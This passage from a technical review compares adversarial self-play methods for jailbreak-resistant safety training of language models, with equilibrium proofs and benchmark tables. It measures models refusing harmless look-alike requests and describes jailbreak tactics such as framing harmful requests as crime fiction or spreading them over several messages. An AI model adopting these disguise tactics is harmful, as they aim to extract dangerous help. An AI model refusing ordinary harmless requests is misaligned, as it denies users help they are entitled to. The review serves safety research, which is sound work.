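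The defender tries to raise $V$ and the attacker tries to lower it. A pair of strategies $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its own strategy while the other stays the same:

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D)\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D^*)\qquad\text{for all }\pi_A,\pi_D$$

The theorem uses a simplified reward. An unsafe answer earns −1, a safe answer earns 0 or more, and a plain refusal always earns 0. At a Nash equilibrium, every possible prompt then gets an answer that the judge scores as safe. For any prompt $x$, the proof comes down to one line:

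$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\text{always refuse})\;=\;0$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker could always send $x$. If that pushed the defender's average below its equilibrium value, the attacker would gain by switching, so the pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. The second holds because the defender could refuse everything, and would switch to that if it earned more than its equilibrium strategy. Refusing everything earns 0, so the defender's average can't be below 0 on any prompt, including those the attacker could send but never does.

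Wen and colleagues point out that this result holds only on average. A defender that answered some prompt harmfully 40% of the time and earned 1 for a good safe answer the other 60% would average 0.2, which satisfies the inequality. They therefore use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Harmful answers then have zero probability, because replacing one with a refusal would always earn more. The average can satisfy the inequality despite harmful answers only where a safe answer can earn more than a refusal. If safe answers to a harmful request can earn at most 0, even a small chance of a harmful answer brings the average below 0.

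### How far the assumptions hold

The proof relies on the assumption that a refusal always earns zero, but this assumption also allows a useless solution. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer beats a refusal, the defender can't earn more by answering, and no prompt can push a refusing defender's reward below zero.

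The criticism applies more to the theorem's simplified game than to the reward Liu and colleagues used in training. Under that reward, the defender earns more by answering a harmless request properly than by refusing it. If the defender always refused, the attacker would switch to harmless requests, and the defender would then gain by answering them. Refusing everything is therefore not an equilibrium under the training reward, as long as the judge labels requests correctly.

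Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues consider computing an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models because there are too many possible prompts and answers.

Getting close to an equilibrium would still help. If each side could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching, each inequality in the proof loosens by $\varepsilon$, and the average reward on the worst prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$. When safe answers to harmful requests earn at most 0, the probability of a harmful answer to the worst prompt is at most $2\varepsilon$, or 10% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. But the limit on the attacker's gain has to hold for every possible attacker, including ones that the training never finds.

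By this standard, the trained models are far from equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender's answers were almost always harmless. But the best-defended Qwen model trained with the full method still had an ASR of 37% on WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts. An attacker at equilibrium would have been using the prompts that succeeded, or others just as effective.

Each step of the proof lets one side change its strategy while the other side's stays fixed. But when the attacker and defender share parameters, an update to the defender also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacks, since training the model to handle a request safely can interfere with training it to produce effective attacks.

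Liu and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the attacker, it refused to rewrite 25% of the requests, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role. The three Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. The Llama defender still improved, but the refusals left it with a quarter fewer attacks to practice on.

The theorem guarantees only that the judge will score every answer as safe, so actual safety depends on the judge being right. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender is not penalized for giving it, so the weakness would remain even at a perfect equilibrium.

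### Self-play compared with RL on fixed prompts

The theorem is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it is worth using. The headline 95% reduction in ASR was on plain requests, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the full method reduced ASR by 38% to 68% in the four models that had already had ordinary safety training.

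To measure the attacker's contribution, Liu and colleagues also trained the defender alone, using RL on fixed prompts. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first three columns show the ASR in percent on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, DAN's shared jailbreaks and HarmBench's adversarial prompts. The fourth shows the percentage of WildJailbreak's disguised look-alikes that the model refused, and the last shows the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality.

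| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Look-alikes refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| RL on fixed prompts | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 21.0 |
| RL on fixed prompts, with SFT data | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with SFT data | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
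| Self-play without reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 37.7 |

Without the added SFT data, self-play was far safer than RL on fixed prompts on all three tests, with about half the ASR on WildJailbreak. Adding the data raised self-play's ASR on WildJailbreak by about 10 points and erased most of its gain on DAN, but made little difference to RL on fixed prompts. With the data, self-play's ASR was still 13 points lower on WildJailbreak, but it had no advantage on DAN.

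The other models show the same pattern. This table compares the two versions that include the SFT data. The last row is for a copy of Llama from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse.

| Model | WildJailbreak: fixed prompts | WildJailbreak: self-play | DAN: fixed prompts | DAN: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
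| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak in every comparison, but on DAN it was very slightly worse for the four ordinary models. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds, so its test prompts are probably closer than DAN's to what the attacker learned to write. Self-play also did better on the adversarial half of WildGuardTest with all five models, so the gain isn't confined to WildJailbreak. But it seems to depend on how much the test attacks resemble those the model generates itself.

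A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two defenders apparently trained on different kinds of prompts. Liu and colleagues took all their RL prompts from WildJailbreak's plain requests and kept its disguised ones for testing, so the defender trained alone apparently got only plain requests, while the self-play defender also got rewritten ones. Self-play therefore changed both whether the training included disguised prompts and whether the attacks adapted. Earlier SFT experiments showed that adding disguised prompts makes a large difference even when the attacks don't adapt. A fairer baseline would use RL on the same number of disguised prompts from a frozen attacker.

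There is separate evidence that the attacker's adapting matters in itself. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's defender models became more robust when they trained against attackers that kept learning than against frozen ones. However, the attacks were prompt injections, which insert instructions that conflict with those of the user or developer.

The experiment also does not compare self-play with training on a small set of example refusals. Both versions use RL and include harmless requests, and both start from models that developers had already trained to be helpful and, with one exception, to refuse. The results bear on what an attacker adds to RL, but they do not directly show how either version would compare with training a model to copy a few hundred refusals.

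### The cost in answer quality and time

Without the SFT data, self-play lowered the 14B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 about as much as RL on fixed prompts did. Most of the loss seems to come from making the model reason in a set format, rather than from the reward or the attacker, because self-play without private reasoning kept the win rate at 37.7% in the ablation. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem and require only their attacker to use the format.

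The SFT data restored the win rate but not the model's ability to follow instructions. The 14B model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format, fell from 80.4% to 74.3% with the full method and to 79.9% with self-play without reasoning. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't change.

Reasoning seems to add little for Qwen2.5-14B. The version without it resisted attacks better than the full method, matched it on answer quality and refused only slightly more look-alikes. The evidence for reasoning comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused 47% of disguised look-alikes after self-play without reasoning, 15% with reasoning, and 6% when the SFT data was added as well. But its ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 2% to 14% and then 21%, so some of the improvement came from the usual trade-off between resisting attacks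 and answering harmless prompts.

False refusals rose more sharply in the Llama copy that began without refusals. The full method cut its ASR on WildJailbreak from 99% to 24%, but raised its refusal rate on disguised look-alikes from 1% to 19%. With RL on fixed prompts and the same SFT data, it refused 11% of the look-alikes.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than RL on fixed prompts, because the model has to write the attacks as well as the answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on four high-end GPUs took 2 hours 43 minutes with self-play, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes on fixed prompts. With the SFT data, the two versions took about the same time on Llama, and self-play took about 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play needs no extra memory, since it still trains only one model.

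### Whether the attacks stay varied

If Jaques's explanation is right, an attacker facing a defender that learns should use a wider range of tactics than one facing a frozen defender. Liu and colleagues used the same seeds to sample about 250 rewrites from each kind of attacker, then had GPT-4o assign each rewrite to one of the 35 tactics from the WildJailbreak project.

The attacker trained alone put 86% of its rewrites, 214 of 248, into one tactic, which embeds the request in a detailed story or situation. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 30%, and two others for 28% and 24%. The researchers summarised the spread with an effective number of tactics, where $p_i$ is the share of rewrites that use tactic $i$:

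$$N_{\text{eff}}=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Four equally common tactics would score exactly 4. The self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the lone attacker 1.9, which clearly supports the idea that an adapting defender prevents the attacker from settling on one trick. The practice is still narrow, though, since the self-play attacker in effect used only about five of the 35 tactics.

Measured by the meanings of the rewrites instead of their tactics, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than the lone attacker's, but only about 4% more diverse than those the model produced before any training. Self-play seems mostly to preserve variety that training against a frozen defender removes.

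The researchers also argue that the self-play attacks are new, because the untrained model assigns them low probability. That model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, was 8.6 on its own attacks and 24.7 on those from the full method. Awkward or incoherent writing would also raise perplexity, so this is weaker evidence of novelty than the count of tactics.

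### Attacks that adapt during testing

Fixed test prompts can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to its answers, so Liu and colleagues also tried PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack used to test TARS. The full method cut the 14B model's ASR from 21.8% to 10.8%, and the smaller Qwen models improved by 39% and 50%. A different classifier from the one used in training judged the answers, which makes the result more convincing. But the researchers compared each model only with its own starting point, so the result doesn't show that self-play defends against PAIR better than RL on fixed prompts does.

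Attacks that spread a request over several messages worked much more often. X-Teaming plans a series of fairly innocent-looking questions that together lead to a harmful answer. It succeeded against the 14B model on 76% of harmful goals before self-play and 66% afterwards. The test used only 50 goals, so the difference is five goals and could easily be chance. For the 7B model the rate fell from 88% to 80%, and for the 3B model from 88% to 62%.

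This weakness is unsurprising, because each round of the game has only one request and one answer, and the theorem covers only single prompts. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote Self-RedTeam, prove that a defender can't solve the problem by judging each message on its own. For example, a traveller might have a harmless reason to ask how to tell whether someone would notice a bag being opened, but in another conversation the same question could complete a plan for theft. A defender that sees only the latest message has to treat the two alike, so if it never helps the thief, it never helps the traveller either. Looking back over a fixed number of messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that reveals the plan may have come earlier.

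They then ran self-play over whole conversations, with separate small sets of added parameters for the attacker and the defender. On held-out goals, the ASR against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model, fell from 17% to 8%, and against Gemma-4-26B from 63% to 49%. False refusals increased again, with the refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak rising from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma.

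## Training a separate attacker model

Self-RedTeam trains one model to attack itself. Three later systems use two models, one to attack and one to defend, and their developers report defenders that resist disguised requests much better than Self-RedTeam's does. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from using two models, because each system also changed other things, such as the reward or the training algorithm. The evidence is better on whether the attacker has to keep learning, although the two experiments that tested this had conflicting results on safety.

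### Reasons for splitting the roles

Wen and colleagues object to shared parameters because the two roles pull on them in opposite directions. Let $g_D$ be the direction in which the parameters should move to raise the defender's reward, and $g_A$ the direction that raises the attacker's. A step of size $\eta$ along the sum of the two changes the defender's reward by roughly

$$\eta\,\big(\|g_D\|^2+g_D\cdot g_A\big)$$

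The second term is negative when the roles conflict, so the attacker's part of the update undoes some of the defender's. The term disappears when the models are separate. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason to use separate models but don't measure the conflict. Liu and colleagues evidently limited the conflict by normalising each role's rewards separately, since all five of their models became safer.

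Paulus and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender, presumably because a user could give the deployed model the attacker's instructions. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because a model can write a disguised request for theft instructions and still refuse to give the instructions. But the argument does hold for users who ask the model to write attacks on other models. Training a separate attacker puts that skill in a model the developer never has to release.

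A separate attacker can also be a model without safety training, which made Llama refuse a quarter of the rewriting tasks in Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues, for example, used a copy of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker.

The main drawback is the computation required. Paulus and colleagues used 16 high-end GPUs for up to 48 hours per run. Wen and colleagues used four GPUs for each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues fitted both models onto four GPUs by training only small sets of added parameters.

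### Three designs

Researchers at Meta released AdvGame in December 2025. MAGIC followed in February 2026, and Microsoft's AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) in June 2026. In all three methods, the attacker rewrites plain requests, but the methods differ in how the two models learn.

| | AdvGame | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Both models at every step, with an online form of DPO | 15 GRPO steps for one model, then 15 for the other | 10 GRPO steps for one model, then 10 for the other |
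| Attacker's starting point | A chat model | A chat model after SFT on example rewrites | A chat model after RL against a frozen GPT-4.1 |
| Attacker's goal | Make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other | Lower the defender's reward | Draw a detailed harmful answer with a coherent rewrite |
| Main aid to stability | Running averages of both models write the training text | One model stays frozen while the other learns | Each reward has its own normalisation |

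### AdvGame

In AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of each plain request. A judge model checks that each version keeps the original meaning, and the defender writes two answers to each version that passes. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the defender to prefer it. The attacker learns from a comparison of its two versions, based on the better answer to each. Using the better answers means the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender, which improved the final results a little.

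The attacker has the defender's goals with harmful and harmless requests swapped. It succeeds if the defender complies with a harmful request, such as the thief's, or deflects a harmless one, such as the traveller's question about pickpockets. Paulus and colleagues chose these goals so that gibberish wouldn't count as a success.

Suppose the judge scores answers to the theft request from 0 to 10 for deflection and for compliance. Advice on bag security might score 9 for deflection and 0 for compliance, theft instructions 0 and 10, and gibberish 0 and 0. An attacker that received the negative of the defender's score would get −9, 0 and 0, so gibberish would earn it as much as the instructions. With the swap, it gets the compliance scores of 0, 10 and 0, so only the instructions earn it a reward.

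The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The first three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on HarmBench's adversarial prompts, WildJailbreak's disguised requests and DAN's shared jailbreaks. The last two give the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, first on WildJailbreak's prompts that resemble jailbreaks and then on XSTest. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO and separate scores for each answer, their closest version to Self-RedTeam.

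| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Disguised look-alikes answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama, no further training | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
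| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame with GRPO | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 45.6 | 80.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

The Qwen results are excellent. The model complied with far fewer attacks and still answered 94.4% of the disguised look-alikes. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3. The Llama results are much less convincing. The defender refused or deflected 30% of the disguised look-alikes, and its ASR on DAN barely changed.

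Paulus and colleagues attribute the problem to the Llama attacker, which they think is too weak to find the harmless rewrites that a cautious defender would wrongly deflect. As a result, they argue, the defender gets little practice at answering them. Self-RedTeam's Llama model has a similar problem, which is consistent with this explanation. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding harmless training prompts that look like attacks, which WildJailbreak's full mix includes, but they left these out to keep the effect of the game visible.

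The GRPO version comes closest to testing the effect of splitting the attacker and defender roles. On Qwen, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was about half of Self-RedTeam's, and it answered 5 percentage points fewer of the disguised look-alikes. It also used the swapped reward and a different judge, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the split. The training algorithm and the pairwise judging account for most of the remaining gap between the GRPO version and the full method.

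AdvGame also made models more resistant to attacks that adapt. Under PAIR, which keeps rewriting its request, the ASR on HarmBench fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 42.5% to 9.1% for Llama. Self-RedTeam's Qwen and Llama models had ASRs of 37.2% and 23.7%, respectively. AdvGame had no advantage under GCG, which adds odd strings of text to the request. Its Qwen model had an ASR of 25.3%, compared with 23.4% for Self-RedTeam's. This isn't surprising, since the KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to readable text.

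In one ablation on Qwen, the attacker learned only to produce output in the right format, not to attack better. The attack success rate against the defender rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Training against a learning attacker therefore made the defender safer, at least on two of the three tests. The ablation measured safety and general usefulness but not false refusals, so some of the gain could come from the defender refusing more harmless requests.

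The other ablation had a larger effect. AdvGame normally keeps a running average of each model's recent parameters and uses these averaged copies to write the attacks and answers. When the current models wrote them instead, the ASR rose to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and 19.9% on HarmBench. AdvGame also returns the averaged copies as its final models, so the averaging itself may explain part of the difference.

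The GRPO version behaved in the opposite way. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 22.3% when the current models wrote the text and 55.6% when the averaged copies did. DPO can learn from pairs of answers that another model wrote, while GRPO's update assumes that the answers come from roughly the model it is changing. Whether freshly sampled answers are the best ones to train on thus depends on the algorithm.

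### A guarantee for each prompt

The subgame-perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use takes its name from the subgame, the smaller game that each possible prompt starts, in which only the defender still has a move. The defender must play as well as possible in every subgame, and the attacker chooses its prompts knowing that it will:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{for every prompt }x$$

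The defender therefore gives only answers that earn the highest reward available for that prompt. Since a refusal scores at least 0, the defender never gives an answer with a negative score.

This works with the reward that MAGIC uses in training, which adds or subtracts 1 point for whether the answer is safe and half a point for whether the model was right to refuse or comply. A harmful answer scores −1.5 if the request was harmful and −0.5 if it was harmless, while every safe answer scores at least 0.5. If both parts were worth 1 point, a harmful answer to a harmless request would score 0 and count as safe under the theorem.

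However, the proof never uses the attacker's half of the definition. Any defender that gives the best possible answer to every prompt satisfies the guarantee, whether it learned from an attacker, from fixed prompts or from demonstrations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training against a second model will produce such a defender. In practice, the defender learns only from the prompts the attacker writes.

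### What a learning attacker changed in MAGIC

Wen and colleagues trained MAGIC's attacker with SFT before starting RL. For the SFT data, they took 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, covering 20 types of rewriting, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write out reasoning that leads from each plain request to its rewrite. They added 20,000 rewritten harmless prompts. For RL, they used 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests.

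Their ablation gives the most detailed evidence on what an attacker contributes. It compares RL on plain prompts, RL against the prepared attacker with its parameters frozen, and RL against attackers that keep learning. The table below gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general answer quality.

| Training | WildJailbreak: ASR | WildJailbreak: harmless answered | XSTest: harmful refused | XSTest: harmless answered | Answer quality |
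|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.1 | 99.2 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| RL on plain prompts | 12.7 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker, prepared | 12.7 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker, unprepared | 8.0 | 87.6 | 98.5 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Learning attacker, prepared (MAGIC) | 19.8 | 96.8 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The full method, which includes a learning attacker, has the highest ASR on WildJailbreak of the four trained versions, so the attacker failed here if its purpose was to lower the ASR. RL on plain prompts, with no attacker, had a lower ASR, and the full results in the paper's appendix show an even lower figure for it, 2.4%.

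But the model trained on plain prompts answered only half of the disguised look-alikes. It still answered nearly every harmless XSTest prompt, so it hadn't become cautious in general. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a disguise. (The paper describes this model's training data once as harmful prompts and once as a mix of harmful and harmless ones, which the XSTest score makes more likely.) By contrast, when Liu and colleagues trained defenders on plain prompts, many attacks succeeded but the defenders refused very few harmless prompts. The same general method can therefore produce either result, depending on details such as the KL penalty, which MAGIC leaves out.

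Adding the frozen attacker fixed most of the problem with disguised look-alikes, but the model then answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 94.0% before training, and its answer quality fell by 10 points. Training the attacker too restored both almost completely.

Adding up the two kinds of error on each test is one way to check whether this is better judgment or just less caution. On XSTest, the share of harmful prompts not refused plus the share of harmless prompts not answered was 25.8% with the frozen attacker and 19.5% with the learning one, so the model got better at telling these prompts apart. On WildJailbreak, the totals were 21.1% and 23.0%, so for disguised prompts, training with the learning attacker mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

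The ablation on Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern more strongly. Going from a frozen to a learning attacker raised the ASR on WildJailbreak from 2.8% to 28.1%, and the share of disguised look-alikes answered from 68.0% to 95.6%. The combined error fell slightly on WildJailbreak, from 34.8% to 32.5%, and sharply on XSTest, from 25.6% to 9.1%. WildGuard was the test judge and Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward, so the pattern doesn't depend on testing with the training judge. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because the paper's main results give the same Llama method an ASR of 14.7% on WildJailbreak, about half the figure in the ablation.

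Adaptation probably helps with harmless prompts because the attacker also earns reward when the defender refuses one, as in Self-RedTeam. If the defender refuses too much, an attacker that is still training can shift toward harmless requests, but a frozen one can't. MAGIC's defender stays frozen during the attacker's turns, so it may have had fewer updates than a defender that trained the whole time, which could also contribute to the higher ASR.

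Freezing the attacker raised the ASR on WildJailbreak in AdvGame's ablation but lowered it in MAGIC's. However, AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only a format, while MAGIC's had been trained on thousands of rewrites. When an attacker starts out weak, training it further helps both it and the defender more. MAGIC also shows that comparing ASRs alone can be misleading, and AdvGame's ablation doesn't report false refusal rates.

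### How strong the attacker should be

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Most attacks failed, so the defender's answers all scored about the same, which gave GRPO little training signal. Training the attacker alone first lets some attacks succeed from the start.

AdvGRPO gives its attacker an attack reward for drawing a harmful answer and a quality reward for writing a faithful, coherent rewrite. Adding the two before normalising can let the less important reward outweigh the more important one. Suppose four rewrites get the scores below, and the quality reward counts half as much as the attack reward.

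| Rewrite | Attack reward | Quality reward | Simple sum | Each normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

When the rewards are simply added, rewrite A scores higher than rewrite D, although A had no success as an attack and D had some. This happens because the attack rewards differ too little to affect the ranking. Normalising each reward separately puts the two on the same scale, and D then scores higher. The attacker benefits most from this, because each prompt the defender answers uses only one of the defender's two rewards, either safety or helpfulness.

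The researchers trained the same Qwen2.5-7B defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and a 14-billion-parameter one. The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer, with an ASR of 21.2% rather than 31.7% on WildJailbreak and 4.7% rather than 8.1% on HarmBench. But it also made more false refusals, answering 88.8% of the disguised look-alikes rather than 95.6%. That 6.8-point drop is about two thirds the size of the 10.5-point improvement on WildJailbreak.

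AdvGRPO's design may partly explain the increase in false refusals. Its attacker rewrites only harmful requests and leaves harmless ones plain, so every disguised request the defender sees in training is harmful. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker rewrites harmless requests too. In the SFT experiments on WildJailbreak, leaving disguised harmless requests out of the training data also increased false refusals, by much more.

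These results come from single runs, and the outcome can vary widely with the random seed. In an ablation with three seeds, the full recipe's ASR on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Starting from an untrained attacker raised the average to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9. The gap of about 10 points is no larger than the uncertainty in the two averages, so the benefit of preparing the attacker is plausible but unproven. Replacing separate normalisation with a simple sum gave a similar average of 30.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Switching between the models at every step instead of every ten made almost no difference.

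All of these runs were stable, and the defender stayed helpful throughout. The results from MAGIC and AdvGRPO suggest that GRPO isn't always erratic. Paulus and colleagues found it erratic in their own game, but they didn't claim that this would hold everywhere.

### Attacks that become alike

Even though the defender was also being trained, AdvGRPO's attacker settled into a few styles. It almost always presented the harmful request as part of a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing. GRPO rewards any framing that works and gives no extra reward for trying a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep word choice more random. One changed the stories' wording and setting somewhat, and the other changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the attacker needs a reward for new strategies.

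Jaques argues that a learning defender keeps the attacker trying new attacks. Self-RedTeam's results fit this argument, but in AdvGRPO the pressure from the defender wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks explain why their defender did poorly on DAN, whose shared jailbreaks do not resemble requests for help with a novel. Training against the larger attacker cut the ASR on HarmBench by three quarters, but lowered it on DAN only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Their explanation is reasonable. Overfitting to a narrow attacker was also a reason to stop training once the attack reward levelled off.

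MAGIC's ablation doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. Its Qwen defender had an ASR of 4.3% on DAN after training against the prepared, learning attacker, whose tactics grew more varied during RL, and the same ASR after RL on plain prompts with no attacker. Varied attacks therefore weren't necessary for resisting DAN, at least in that system. None of the three projects isolated the effect of variety by training one defender against a narrow attacker and another against a varied attacker of equal strength.

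### The same model with three different scores

Liu et al. released the Qwen2.5-7B model they trained with Self-RedTeam, and Wen et al. and Paulus et al. each tested it on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered in each test, next to the percentage the same group measured for Qwen2.5-7B before training.

| Tested by | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Change |
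|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 94.8 | 96.0 | +1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 94.0 | 90.4 | −3.6 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 82.4 | 82.8 | +0.4 |

The XSTest scores for Self-RedTeam span 13 points, or about 33 of the 250 prompts, which is more than most of the differences these papers use to rank methods. Much of that spread must come from the scoring, since Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o with their own instructions, also scored the untrained model about 12 points lower than the others did. The papers also disagree on whether the score rose or fell after Self-RedTeam training, so it is unclear whether the training caused any false refusals.

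Copying a score from one paper into another makes this worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues listed Self-RedTeam's 82.8%, taken from Paulus and colleagues, beside their own score of 95.6% for the untrained model. Self-RedTeam therefore seems to have lost 13 points, although it gained slightly in the tests that produced its score. AdvGame's 81.2% has the same problem. With the smaller attacker, AdvGRPO matched the untrained model's 95.6%, which shows that it caused no extra refusals on XSTest but not that it beats the other two.

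The choice of judge can also change how much a method seems to help. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of about 25% on HarmBench's plain requests according to both Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o. After MAGIC, its ASR was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Self-RedTeam's model shows a similar gap, with 4.7% and 19.4%, even though it trained with WildGuard. MAGIC's gap may therefore not come from the model learning the mistakes of its training judge, Qwen3Guard. Either kind of safety training may produce borderline answers on which the two judges differ.

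Comparing each model with its own starting point, under the same judge, is safer than comparing scores across papers. On WildJailbreak, three groups measured ASRs between 69.6% and 86.4% for the Qwen model before this training, but they found similar reductions from Self-RedTeam, of about two fifths (43%, 37% and 41%). AdvGame cut the rate by 88%, MAGIC by 72%, and AdvGRPO by 63% with the smaller attacker and 75% with the larger. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is too large for scoring differences to explain, and Paulus and colleagues tested both models themselves. The order of MAGIC and AdvGRPO could easily change with another judge or random seed.

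## Combining demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Most developers use demonstrations and reinforcement learning (RL) as stages of one process. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected a few thousand safety demonstrations and then switched to RL from human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations usually comes first, so that RL has some safe answers to reward. RL can also come first, to find better answers that SFT then makes more common.

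### Deciding the order and size of the stages

The order depends largely on how often the model already answers safely. Suppose it refuses a disguised request for theft instructions with probability $q$ on each try. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal is

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{q}$$

That is about 30 samples if $q$ is 10%, 300 if it is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At 10%, a developer can use the model's own refusals, either through RL or by sampling answers and training on the best ones. At 0.1%, supplying a demonstration takes far less effort. Lee and colleagues found that a temporary instruction to refuse also worked for a small model that almost always complied.

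The amount of sampling and judging also matters. RL on $P$ prompts, with $G$ answers per prompt and $E$ passes through the data, requires sampling and judging $P\times G\times E$ answers. With 1,000 prompts, eight answers per prompt and three passes, that is 24,000 answers. Sampling 64 answers per prompt once, as Gupta and colleagues did for their SFT data, would produce 64,000 from the same 1,000 prompts. SFT on a model's own answers therefore doesn't always take less computation than RL, although it took Lee and colleagues about a seventh of the time.

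SFT can also be overdone. If it teaches the model to refuse the traveller's question about pickpockets 999 times in 1,000, a group of eight answers will contain at least one proper answer only 0.8% of the time, so RL will almost never reward one. The false refusal then persists through the RL stage even if the reward is well designed. This may partly explain why a light SFT stage worked better than a heavy one in TARS. Jia and colleagues similarly warn that excessive SFT makes reasoning models less flexible.

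A sensible plan is to use just enough SFT that the model regularly gives good answers to both harmful requests and harmless prompts that resemble them, then focus RL on prompts where its answers still vary. Few projects have tested how much SFT this takes.

### CHASE: reinforcement learning, then copying

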